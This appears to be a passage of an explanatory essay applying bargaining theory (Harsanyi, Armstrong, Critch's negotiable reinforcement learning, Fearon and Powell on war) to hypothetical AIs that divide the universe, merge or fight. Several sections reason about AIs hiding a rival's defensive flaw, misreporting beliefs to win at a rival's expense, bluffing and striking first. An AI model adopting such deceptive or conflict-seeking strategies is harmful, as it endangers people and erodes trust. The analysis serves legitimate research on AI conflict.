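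Logarithmic utility also changes how the odds of victory affect the bargain. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI with this utility function would accept any share, however small, to avoid a risk of ending up with nothing. If the loser of a war gets nothing, both AIs prefer any split that gives each of them something to fighting, whatever their chances of winning. If the loser would keep 1 per cent and the winner the rest, the paperclip AI would accept as little as 16 per cent and the thumbtack AI as little as 6 per cent. The Nash solution would still give the paperclip AI about 59 per cent, but both AIs would prefer any split that gave it between 16 and 94 per cent to war.

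Two AIs cannot choose to have diminishing returns, because whether returns diminish depends on what the AIs want. To get a 60–40 split, they could give their successor logarithmic utilities that neither of them has. But the successor would then be more cautious than either of them and would turn down gambles that both would take.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Given these repairs, the main reason to insist on a weighted sum is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe its setting as a society whose members all maximize expected utility and a planner who does the same on their behalf. If the planner respects the members' unanimous preferences about uncertain prospects, the planner's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. Harsanyi saw this as a strong argument for utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total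 well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call the theorem a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* gives a short argument that shows why the theorem holds. In the world (2, 0), the first person has utility 2 and the second has 0. Suppose the group is indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Because the group maximizes expected utility, a coin toss between these two worlds must be exactly as good for it as (2, 0). But the toss gives each person an expected utility of 1, the same as in the world (1, 1). Since both people are indifferent between the toss and (1, 1), the group must be too. So (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), which means that only the total counts and an equal distribution has no value of its own.

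The theorem implies that a merged AI that does not maximize a weighted sum must either break the rules of expected utility, as a machine that strictly preferred Dai's coin toss would, or sometimes act against the wishes of both parents, as the machine with fixed shares does. The theorem assumes that the group's ranking, like each member's, should follow expected utility. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* defends this assumption as a way to make ethical decisions consistent. Two AIs trying to avoid a war have no particular need for that consistency, and they could reasonably give it up if keeping it would leave one of them with nothing.

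Critch's proof relies on a related result, the supporting-hyperplane theorem. On a graph with one AI's expected utility on each axis, you can lay a ruler against any point on the outer edge of the attainable region so that the whole region lies on one side. The ruler's slope gives the weights for which no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than the chosen one.

The theorem allows other points to tie with this one for the highest sum. For two AIs with square-root utilities, the edge is a quarter circle and the ruler touches it at a single point. For two AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount, the edge is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ruler lies along the whole line when the weights are equal, and otherwise touches it only at one end. Dai's threshold AIs have the same straight edge, made up of lotteries.

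A 60–40 split of the universe is therefore Pareto optimal and maximizes a weighted sum, but the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so the parties' odds of winning can affect the deal only through an extra rule for choosing among splits with the same weighted sum.

### A weighted sum with a tie-breaker

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends this combination in *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell*. He starts with two people about to bargain over a few euros. One of them will also have the option of receiving an aircraft carrier, in which case the other gets nothing. If they wait until they know who has this option, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard bargaining rule, gives that person a 50% chance of the carrier and the other person a 50% chance of €3. Before they know, each can therefore expect a quarter of a carrier and 75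 cents on average. Both would do better to agree in advance that whoever has the option takes the carrier, which gives each of them half a carrier on average.

Armstrong generalizes this to any set of possible bargaining situations. The players should choose a number µ once and then maximize U₁ + µU₂ in every situation, where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities. No other plan can be better for both players, because it would need a higher weighted sum in at least one situation, and they have already chosen the highest sum available in each. He also proves the converse, that every plan that is Pareto optimal across all the situations has this form. The proof extends to a series of games if they are independent, which they would not be if the first prize were a left shoe and the second were the matching right shoe.

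A commenter on the post asked why someone should keep such a promise after learning that the other player has the carrier. This is a serious problem for two people who stay separate, but less serious for AIs that merge before they learn which of them will benefit, since neither is around later to change its mind.

Armstrong's argument works best when the successor faces many different decisions. Suppose the universe has ten regions. Region 1 could yield 1 unit of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks, region 2 could yield 2 or 9, and so on up to region 10, which could yield 10 or 1. A successor that gave paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 would use regions 5 to 10 for paperclips and regions 1 to 4 for thumbtacks. It would make 45 paperclips and 34 thumbtacks, out of a possible 55 of each. Splitting every region 60–40 would yield only 33 and 22, the same amounts the two AIs could expect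 from a war that did no damage. Both would accept the weighted sum, even though each values its product in proportion to the amount.

When all the regions are alike, the tie-breaker has to determine the split. Armstrong's example of a tie is two people dividing €10 when µ is 1 and each values every euro equally. He calls such situations rare and assumes that the players have some method for choosing. They are rare because any small change in µ or in costs removes the tie, but that change also gives everything to one side, so the successor's behaviour would depend on tiny differences. With equal weights and a 60–40 tie-breaker, it would make the agreed mix if the two products cost exactly the same, but if thumbtacks turned out to be 0.1 per cent cheaper, it would make only thumbtacks.

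### Choosing the scale

The players still have to agree on µ. Each wants the other's utility to count for as little as possible, and Armstrong admits that this is an ordinary one-off bargain with no superior method for settling it. They could use the Nash solution or pick a common currency such as euros. If they used another weighted sum, they would have to agree on its weights too.

One commenter suggests treating µ as the product of two numbers. The first converts one player's units of utility into the other's, and the second reflects how much each player matters in the deal. A win probability could at most supply the second number. Armstrong warns against fixing µ and then letting the players rescale their utilities, because rescaling can change which option a weighted sum selects. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI serving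 many people, likewise chooses one utility function for each person before adding them.

Scoring each AI's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1 can leave one AI with too little influence, though it might seem fair. In a later post, *Gains from trade*, Armstrong reports that people at his institute had looked for a single correct way to settle negotiations or merge moral theories. A weighted sum seemed right to them, but every way of choosing the weights had problems. He writes that this "min-max" weighting had the most good properties but was "a very silly one". To see how this scale can go wrong, suppose the thumbtack AI gives thumbtacks 1, paperclips 0 and a universe of staples −9. Stretching its scale to cover the staples shrinks the gap between thumbtacks and paperclips to a tenth of its previous size. The AI would then lose most of its influence over the choice between thumbtacks and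 paperclips because it strongly dislikes staples.

A weighted sum may also fail when one goal is much harder to satisfy than the other, because the successor may ignore the harder goal completely. If the parents know beforehand which goal is harder, they can give it more weight. But chance events after the merger may decide which goal is harder, and then no weight chosen in advance will protect both parents in every case.

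This is less damaging if the parents judge the deal by what they expect on average. Suppose a discovery will double the output of either paperclips or thumbtacks, with equal probability. A successor with equal weights would make only the product whose output had doubled. Each parent would then have a half chance of getting twice the normal maximum, so its expected value would be 1, compared with 0.75 from a guaranteed half of the resources. Both should accept the deal, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

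The calculation works only if the parents have thought of the possible discoveries and agree that the chances are even. Harsanyi's theorem has a similar limit. Pivato and Tchouante note that its framework assumes known, objective probabilities. In a second example from Dai's September 2008 message, two AIs refuse to merge only because they hold different beliefs.

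## Two owners of one machine who disagree about the future

The two AIs in Dai's second example have the same goals. They find a safe with a combination lock and learn that they may try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started with different beliefs. They have to decide beforehand whether to merge.

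If the AIs stay separate, each will try its own guess, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. They could instead build a successor whose beliefs are the average of theirs. If neither AI sees any chance in the other's guess, the successor gives each guess a probability of 45 per cent. An attempt is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the successor tries neither combination. Dai points out that both AIs can foresee this and will refuse to merge.

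Giving one parent's beliefs more weight in the average would not satisfy both parents. The successor will pay for an attempt only if it thinks the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, and it cannot think that about two different combinations.

### Critch's theorem

In a 2017 paper, Critch works out what a successor has to do when its owners disagree like this. His machine runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step it observes something and then acts, and it remembers everything. The owners agree on which observations and actions are possible, but each has its own probabilities for how the world works and its own utility function. Each owner's picture of the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of its surroundings.

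The derivation starts from Critch's result that a Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. Each owner judges a policy by its own beliefs, so the sum is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where E₁ is the average under the first owner's probabilities and E₂ is the average under the second owner's.

Critch then imagines a machine that has only one owner and does not know which of two worlds it is in. A biased coin flip chose the world at the start. With probability w₁, the world works as the first of the original two owners believes, and that owner's utility function is the right one to pursue. With probability w₂, the same holds for the second. The machine's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum above, so the same policy is best for both this problem and the original one.

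A machine in that position would learn from what it saw. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, it would multiply the probability of each world by how likely that world made the observations. In the original problem, the probabilities of the two worlds are the owners' weights. Critch therefore proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, it always chooses the action that maximizes this sum:

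w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that the first owner's original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed, taking the machine's actions as given. The expected utilities now take those observations into account. They also depend on what the machine will do later, so one finds the policy by solving the last step first and working backwards.

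The machine therefore judges each owner's interests by that owner's beliefs, which means it has no single set of beliefs. It also shifts priority over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predicted its observations. If the owners disagree only about goals, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights never change, so Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is a special case.

A successor of this kind would solve the problem of the safe. Suppose each AI's dollar pays for its own guess, and the contents go to the AI whose guess works. The successor uses each AI's own beliefs to value that AI's guess, which gives 2.7 for both, so it tries both. Neither AI has a reason to refuse the merger, although at least one guess must be wrong.

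### A bet over future control

Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The paperclip AI assigns a probability of 0.8 to some event happening in the first year, and the staple AI assigns it 0.4.

| | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weight × probability, if the event happens | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| New weight, if the event happens | 0.48/0.64 = 0.75 | 0.16/0.64 = 0.25 |
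| Weight × probability, if it does not | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| New weight, if it does not | 0.12/0.36 ≈ 0.33 | 0.24/0.36 ≈ 0.67 |

The two AIs are in effect betting control of the successor. Suppose both have logarithmic utility, so that the successor divides resources in proportion to the weights. The paperclip AI expects an average share of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.67, which is more than the 0.6 it would get from a guaranteed 60–40 split. The staple AI expects 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.50, which is more than its guaranteed 0.4. The two expectations add up to more than the whole, which is possible only because the AIs disagree. Both would prefer the bet to the guaranteed split, even though logarithmic utility makes them averse to risk.

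A Pareto optimal policy must include such bets. If the machine could settle one more bet that both owners would like to make, adding it would improve the policy for both, so the policy without it was not Pareto optimal.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. For each of them, half the cake has a utility of 20 and the whole cake 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal division.

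A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If Alice's weight is below one third, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour. Between one third and two thirds it cuts the cake in half, and above two thirds it gives Alice everything. Critch and Russell also check the borderline weights and find that none gives both owners 27. A robot with shifting weights can start each owner at 0.5. If it sees a red cake, Alice's weight rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and she gets the whole cake.

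A machine that runs for a long time settles many bets. Suppose the two AIs disagree about a new event every day, one always giving it a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4, and the event happens on four days out of five.

| Days | Staple AI's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.08% |

Even a small disagreement can remove nearly all of an AI's weight. The staple AI had negotiated a weight of 40 per cent, to match its chance of winning a war. If it had given each event a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.4, that weight would still have fallen to about 0.06 per cent after a thousand events, because its forecasts would have been slightly worse than its rival's.

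### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) named the approach in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and built a small working example. The machine moves north, south, east or west across a grid that represents a frozen lake. The grid has two goal squares, and each owner wants the machine to reach a different one. One owner is confident that every move will succeed, while the other believes that a fifth of moves will fail and take the machine to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

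In the first test, every move succeeded. The machine first headed for the cautious owner's goal in the top right corner, but after eight moves it turned and went to the confident owner's goal. The cautious owner had given each move a 0.8 probability of success, which made the probability of eight successes about 0.17. The confident owner had been certain that all eight would succeed. The confident owner's weight had therefore grown about sixfold relative to the cautious owner's.

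In the second test, the lake was slippery and the first move failed. The confident owner had given this no chance, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. The machine went to the cautious owner's goal. If the confident owner had allowed a 1 per cent chance of a failed move, its relative weight would have fallen by a factor of 20, and about fourteen successful moves in a row would have restored it. Owners of such a machine have a strong reason never to give anything a probability of zero.

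Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect along the way, since an owner that expects little more from the machine may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey in a world that worked as the losing owner believed. When every move succeeded, the cautious owner expected a high reward until the machine turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The confident owner lost hope of a reward as soon as the machine first slipped.

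These tests confirm that a program can carry out the theorem's instructions, but they don't show whether real parties would accept them. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviewers' comments. One reviewer complained that the machine could see its exact position throughout, although the theory is about machines that see only part of their surroundings. Another pointed out that the work was not really reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error, because the program calculated its policy from models it had from the start.

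### Bets that look bad from outside

The cake bet can look like a mistake to an outsider who thinks red and green equally likely, because it gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 15 each, while cutting the cake in half would give them 20 each. They both prefer the bet only because their beliefs contradict each other. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. One remedy is to let a unanimous preference bind the group only when its members agree on the probabilities. The group then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities, using an average of their beliefs, so with equal weights it would cut the cake in half.

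However, in the case of the safe, both AIs refused to merge into a successor with averaged beliefs. A government could impose such averaging on citizens who would rather bet, but two AIs that are free to reject a merger will each use their own beliefs to compare it with their alternatives.

Critch does not recommend the outcome that his theorem describes. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he said that an owner with false beliefs may agree to cooperate only because of them. He gave a hypothetical example in which he agreed to use a recording service for the interview because he thought it protected his privacy, while Filan knew that it did not. Both would have liked the plan beforehand, but only Critch would have regretted it. He sees a trade-off between getting parties to cooperate and treating them fairly, and his worst case is that somebody runs the formula for people who do not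 realize what they have staked.

Filan replied that people already live with institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch answered that many people object to the stock market for that reason, because it concentrates wealth among those who can afford the best predictions. Filan's comparison is also weak because an investor who is doing badly can stop trading, but an AI that has merged cannot withdraw from the remaining bets.

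Separate owners who survive the deal have the opposite problem. Critch and Russell observe that the bets help a negotiation only if the owners are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. The cautious owner on the frozen lake would have wanted to switch the machine off at the ninth move.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the starting weights, and the first omission Critch lists is the owners' alternatives to a deal. The parties could still set these weights from their win probabilities, as in the 60–40 argument. Disagreement about later events then makes a merger easier to accept, since each side expects to win the bets. But conflicting estimates of who would win a war make any deal harder to reach.

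The assumption that the owners have common knowledge of their disagreement is demanding. Each must know what the other believes, know that the other knows this, and so on, and still not want to change its mind. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann shows that two rational parties who started from the same beliefs would agree once their opinions were common knowledge, so the owners must have started from different beliefs. Critch told Filan that people do start from different beliefs, but he doubted that they often have common knowledge of a disagreement. In his experience, further discussion of apparently stubborn disputes reveals a misunderstanding or information that only one side has. When one side knows more, he suggested, the other might give up some of its weight in exchange for the information.

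The machine also needs the owners' true beliefs, and the method only partly discourages lying. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that it prevents cheating, since an owner who reports a model that predicts badly will lose influence. But an owner can still gain by misreporting. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, suppose that the paperclip AI honestly reports 0.8 and the staple AI believes 0.4. The staple AI would do better to claim about 0.54. Its share would then be 31 per cent if the event happened and 61 per cent if it did not, instead of 25 and 67. By pretending to disagree less, it makes a smaller bet at better odds, at the paperclip AI's expense. Critch himself lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and adds that owners may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

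Finally, the theorem treats the owners as perfect reasoners who change their beliefs only when they observe something. Critch told Filan that this would take infinite computation, and that real people and computers also change their beliefs by thinking. For instance, two AIs with the same evidence might disagree about whether some enormous number is prime, while a perfect reasoner would already know the answer. The theorem has no rule for how their weights should change when one of them finishes the calculation.

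### Updateless agents

Dai has suggested that updateless decision theory, which he invented, may avoid the shift in weights. An updateless agent never revises its original beliefs. It uses them to choose a complete plan, and uses observations only to determine which part of the plan to carry out.

This usually changes the description but not the behaviour. Critch's machine can also choose its whole plan at the start, using fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The best plan would still favour the paperclip AI in the futures that the paperclip AI thought more likely. Unlike an AI that updates, an updateless staple AI would not regret losing the bet, because it would still care about the futures it had expected.

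The behaviour does change if the parties care about what the machine would have done in situations that never arose. The forum post *Geometric UDT* describes a machine that gives a 50 per cent probability each to humans valuing puppies and humans valuing rainbows, and will soon see decisive evidence. Making rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each possible set of values concerns only the world in which it is correct, the best plan is to follow the evidence, which has an expected value of 95. But if people who value puppies also care about how many puppies the machine would have made in the rainbow world, and vice versa, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so an updateless machine will make rainbows whatever it learns.

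If each possibility were a separate owner, the evidence would no longer shift priority between them, but the puppy owner would get nothing even if its forecasts were perfect.

The post's remedy is to treat the possible sets of values as parties to a bargain. Their fallback is what an ordinary machine that learns from evidence would do. As in Nash's solution, the machine chooses the plan with the largest product of gains over that fallback, so each party does at least as well, judged by its own values, as it would have done with the ordinary machine. The method fails if two of the sets of values are exactly opposed. Any gain for one would then be a loss for the other, so the product could never rise above zero, and the method would not favor a plan that helped all the other parties.

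Few people have worked on negotiable reinforcement learning. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers in different groups were interested, but that no laboratory had pursued it. Critch and Russell's list of future work includes the case where the owners still exist after building the machine and can act on their own. Any two AIs that have made a deal without merging are in that position.

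## States on the brink of war: why bargains fail

States that sign a treaty stay separate and armed. In 1995 Fearon asked why states ever go to war when there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, like the splits between 0.55 and 0.65 that suited the paperclip and thumbtack AIs. Some leaders are irrational, and some profit from wars while other people bear the losses. Fearon set these cases aside and asked whether rational leaders who consider all the losses could still go to war.

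He argues that several familiar explanations for war, such as that nothing prevents states from fighting or that each side expects to gain more than it would lose, do not explain why states fail to reach a bargain. In his example, two people can either agree on a split of $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with equal chances. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both expect to gain from it, but an even split would give them $50 each. The expected gain from fighting therefore cannot explain why they would turn down the split.

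Fearon accepts three explanations for why states fail to reach a bargain and go to war. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them could gain by breaking it later. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide, though he finds this less convincing as a cause of war.

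### When both sides expect to win

Suppose the paperclip AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and the thumbtack AI thinks it has a 60% chance. Each demands at least as much as it expects to get by fighting.

| Cost of war to each AI | Paperclip AI demands | Thumbtack AI demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
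| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The prize is worth 1, so agreement is possible only if the combined cost of war is at least the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1. Here that amount is 0.3, so agreement becomes possible when war costs each side 0.15.

Under the strict definition of rationality that Fearon uses, two agents with the same information must reach the same estimate, so the AIs could disagree only if they knew different things. Critch's owners, who start from different beliefs, would not count as rational in this sense. Human analysts with the same facts may still disagree because wars are complicated, but Fearon treats this as a limit on their reasoning. Very capable AIs might handle that complexity better, but they would still have secrets. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure.

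Two sides can also agree on the odds and still fight. Suppose both know that the paperclip AI has a 0.6 chance of winning and would lose 0.05 by fighting, but only the thumbtack AI knows its own losses. The paperclip AI can make one offer, and it thinks those losses are equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, so the least its rival would accept is either 0.35 or 0.15.

- If it asks for 0.65, the thumbtack AI always accepts, so the offer is worth 0.65.
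- If it asks for 0.85, the thumbtack AI accepts half the time and otherwise fights, so the offer is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.70.

The paperclip AI does better on average with the greedy offer, which leads to war half the time. Fearon proves that, under very broad conditions, the best offer carries some risk of war. An observer who knew everything the paperclip AI knew could not tell whether war would follow, so *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

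### Bluffs and secrets

The thumbtack AI could say that its losses would be small. But it would want to say this even if they were large, so the paperclip AI would learn nothing from the statement. Fearon sees the same problem in July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

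A signal is convincing only if a bluffer would not want to send it. A state that mobilizes its army shows that it is serious partly because mobilizing makes war more likely. Some small states even fight wars they expect to lose, to show that they are hard to subdue.

A party may also have to hide its strength. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 per cent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia refused because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining the Japanese war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

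The same could happen to an AI that has found a flaw in its rival's defences. Suppose the flaw raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 without the rival knowing. If each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, the AI demands at least 0.65 and the rival at least 0.45, which adds up to more than there is to divide. If the AI reveals the flaw, the rival repairs it, and even odds lead to an equal split. The AI would do better to keep quiet and fight, because it expects 0.65 from war and would get only 0.5 from the deal.

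The rival could promise, before seeing any evidence, to accept a 70–30 split if the AI proves that it has such an advantage. If the flaw is real, the rival gets 0.30 instead of the 0.25 it could expect from war, and the AI gets 0.70 instead of 0.65. But once the rival has seen and repaired the flaw, it could break its promise and expect 0.45 from a war at even odds. Even claiming to have a secret advantage gives the rival a reason to look for it. The two could instead hand everything to a joint successor that inspects both and then sets each one's share. They would have to merge before either knew its share, and each would have to be sure that the other had kept nothing back.

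### Simulated wars and dice

AIs that disagree about their odds in a war could use a test to decide who gets the disputed resources. They might fight over 1 per cent of the resources, or simulate the whole war, and let the winner take everything. Suppose one side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and the other puts its own at 0.6. They would expect to get 0.70 and 0.60 of the resources from a simulated war, but only 0.65 and 0.55 from a real one, after losses from the fighting. Both would prefer the simulation, even though they still disagreed about the odds. If they disliked risk, they could run it a thousand times and divide the resources according to how often each side won.

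The simulation would have to include both AIs' secret weapons and plans, so each AI would need to trust whoever ran it. A small real war would not require either AI to disclose anything beforehand, but it might be a poor guide to a large one. If the small war's result were not binding, both AIs would also hold back their best weapons in case they had to fight again.

The loser of a draw might also fight anyway, as the staple AI could. Dai gave an example with two countries, in reply to the suggestion that agents fight only when they lack common knowledge of who would win. Both sides know that country A has a 0.9 probability of conquering country B, and that war would cost each $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten results. But A could attack even if it lost the roll, which would raise B's total risk of conquest to 0.9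 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B would do better to refuse the roll. B also cannot safely surrender in return for a payment worth its 10 per cent chance of avoiding conquest, because A could take the payment back once it was in control.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses similar reasoning to reject indivisibility as a separate cause of war. Fearon had already noted that states can pay each other or take turns, and that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War could in theory have ended with the two candidates alternating as king, though probably nobody thought to propose this. Powell shows that a lottery, like the one open to the paperclip and staple AIs, would always be better for both sides than war. He compares it to arbitration between two firms that want to avoid an expensive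 lawsuit. Arbitration helps them only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards, and states fight over indivisible things because they cannot bind themselves to accept the result of a lottery.

### When power is about to shift

More information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew surer of Hitler's aims. He also cites Fearon's work on civil wars. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they continue.

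Powell's main explanation for why bargains fail is a large and rapid change in the balance of power. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, but new factories will raise it to 0.8 next year. Both AIs know this, and war would reduce each one's expected payoff by 0.05 whether they fought now or next year.

| | Now | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI's chance of winning | 0.60 | 0.80 |
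| Least the paperclip AI will accept | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Thumbtack AI's expected result from war | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Most the thumbtack AI can get by agreement | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The thumbtack AI can expect 0.35 by fighting now and at most 0.25 by waiting, so it attacks. The paperclip AI would willingly promise never to take more than 0.60, but next year it would do better by demanding more. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily because it fears a future attack.

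The paperclip AI could try to compensate its rival in advance by giving it everything until the factories are ready. If that year accounts for a twentieth of all the value the two will ever receive, the thumbtack AI can expect at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.29, which is still less than 0.35. For the offer to reach 0.35, the year would have to account for more than 13 per cent of the total.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the parties save by not fighting. Here the shift is 0.20 and the saving is 0.10, so the condition holds. If the paperclip AI's chance rose by 0.05 a year for four years instead, the condition would not hold, because each shift would be smaller than the saving. Fast shifts are a worry with AI systems because software that can copy itself onto newly acquired computers might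 gain strength much faster than a state can raise an army.

Both AIs would gain from merging today with weights fixed at 60–40, assuming the successor divides resources in that proportion. They would get 0.60 and 0.40, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 from war. When the factories open, there will be no separate paperclip AI to exploit them. The paperclip AI gives up its hope of a larger share next year, but it could not have realized that hope if its rival was going to attack first. If the factories were still a secret, however, the paperclip AI would have good reason to delay the merger until they were finished.

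Fearon mentions another remedy, in which the rising side gives away part of its new strength. The paperclip AI could hand over enough of the factories to keep the odds at 60–40. The two AIs would remain separate systems, and the thumbtack AI would have to watch for the next shift in strength.

### First strikes and strategic concessions

Fearon illustrates a second commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter this by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim would be dead.

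For example, the paperclip AI's chance of winning might be 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if its rival does. With a war cost of 0.05 each, the paperclip AI needs a share of at least 0.65 not to attack, and the thumbtack AI needs at least 0.45. These shares add up to more than 1, so no split can satisfy both. Both would still prefer many splits to a war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a party that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first.

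Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 overestimated these advantages, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. Fearon thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of workable deals, which makes bluffing and secrecy more dangerous. Two AIs that could disable each other's computers within seconds might have few workable deals left.

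Concessions can also shift power. Czechoslovakia in 1938 was both a prize and a source of military strength, so giving up part of it made further demands harder to resist. Fearon later showed that this need not lead to war if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. The weaker side then gives way step by step. Powell finds that war becomes certain only when one concession changes the odds abruptly. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and the parties are very patient, the odds must jump by at least 11 percentage points for war to be certain. A mountain pass would rarely shift the odds that much, but a single large data centre might if two AIs were dividing up computing power.

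### The cost of staying armed

The argument so far has assumed that keeping the peace requires no spending, but two parties that divide the resources may have to arm themselves indefinitely to protect their shares. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, who worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether the United States might, in that case, have a duty to start the war at the best possible moment.

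If deterrence reduced each AI's payoff by 0.08 over the whole future, a 60–40 division would leave them with 0.52 and 0.32. Both would prefer a war, worth 0.55 and 0.35 to them, if the winner could then disarm. A 60–40 merger would give them 0.60 and 0.40, because the successor would have no rival to deter. Avoiding deterrence is a stronger reason to merge than the savings on contracts and trade that Dai began with in 2008, at least while no third power remains.

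### Parties that are not single agents

Fearon treats each state as one decision-maker, although he thinks an important cause of war is that some leaders escape the losses it brings. Powell models a state with two factions and shows how their rivalry can make a war abroad unavoidable.

Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. The state as a whole would accept as little as 54 per cent of the prize, and its opponent would concede up to 64 per cent. But the state has two factions, and whichever is in power takes 80 per cent of whatever the state has and leaves the rest to the other. The present rulers have a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if the state settles and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war. If it loses, both factions get nothing.

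- A settlement that gives the state a share x is worth 0.5 × 0.8x + 0.5 × 0.2x = 0.5x to the rulers.
- War is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40 to them.

The rulers will not settle for less than 0.80, so the state goes to war. Each faction would gain if the other could promise not to exploit its chance of taking power after a settlement, but nobody can enforce such a promise.

An AI system could have similar divisions if it consisted of many agents trained for different tasks. The agents in charge of weapons might expect to lose most of their computing power in peacetime. The system might be able to redesign itself to remove such conflicts, though. A divided system would find a merger especially hard to accept, because the merger would abolish the positions its ruling faction held.

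### Capable bargainers with incompatible rules

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AIs, doubts that intelligence alone would solve these problems. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AIs might fail to avoid wars that harm their own interests, and that a war that is terrible for people might do the AIs little harm. If the harm to each AI equaled only 0.01 of the value of what they were fighting over, no deal would be acceptable to both once their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 1.02.

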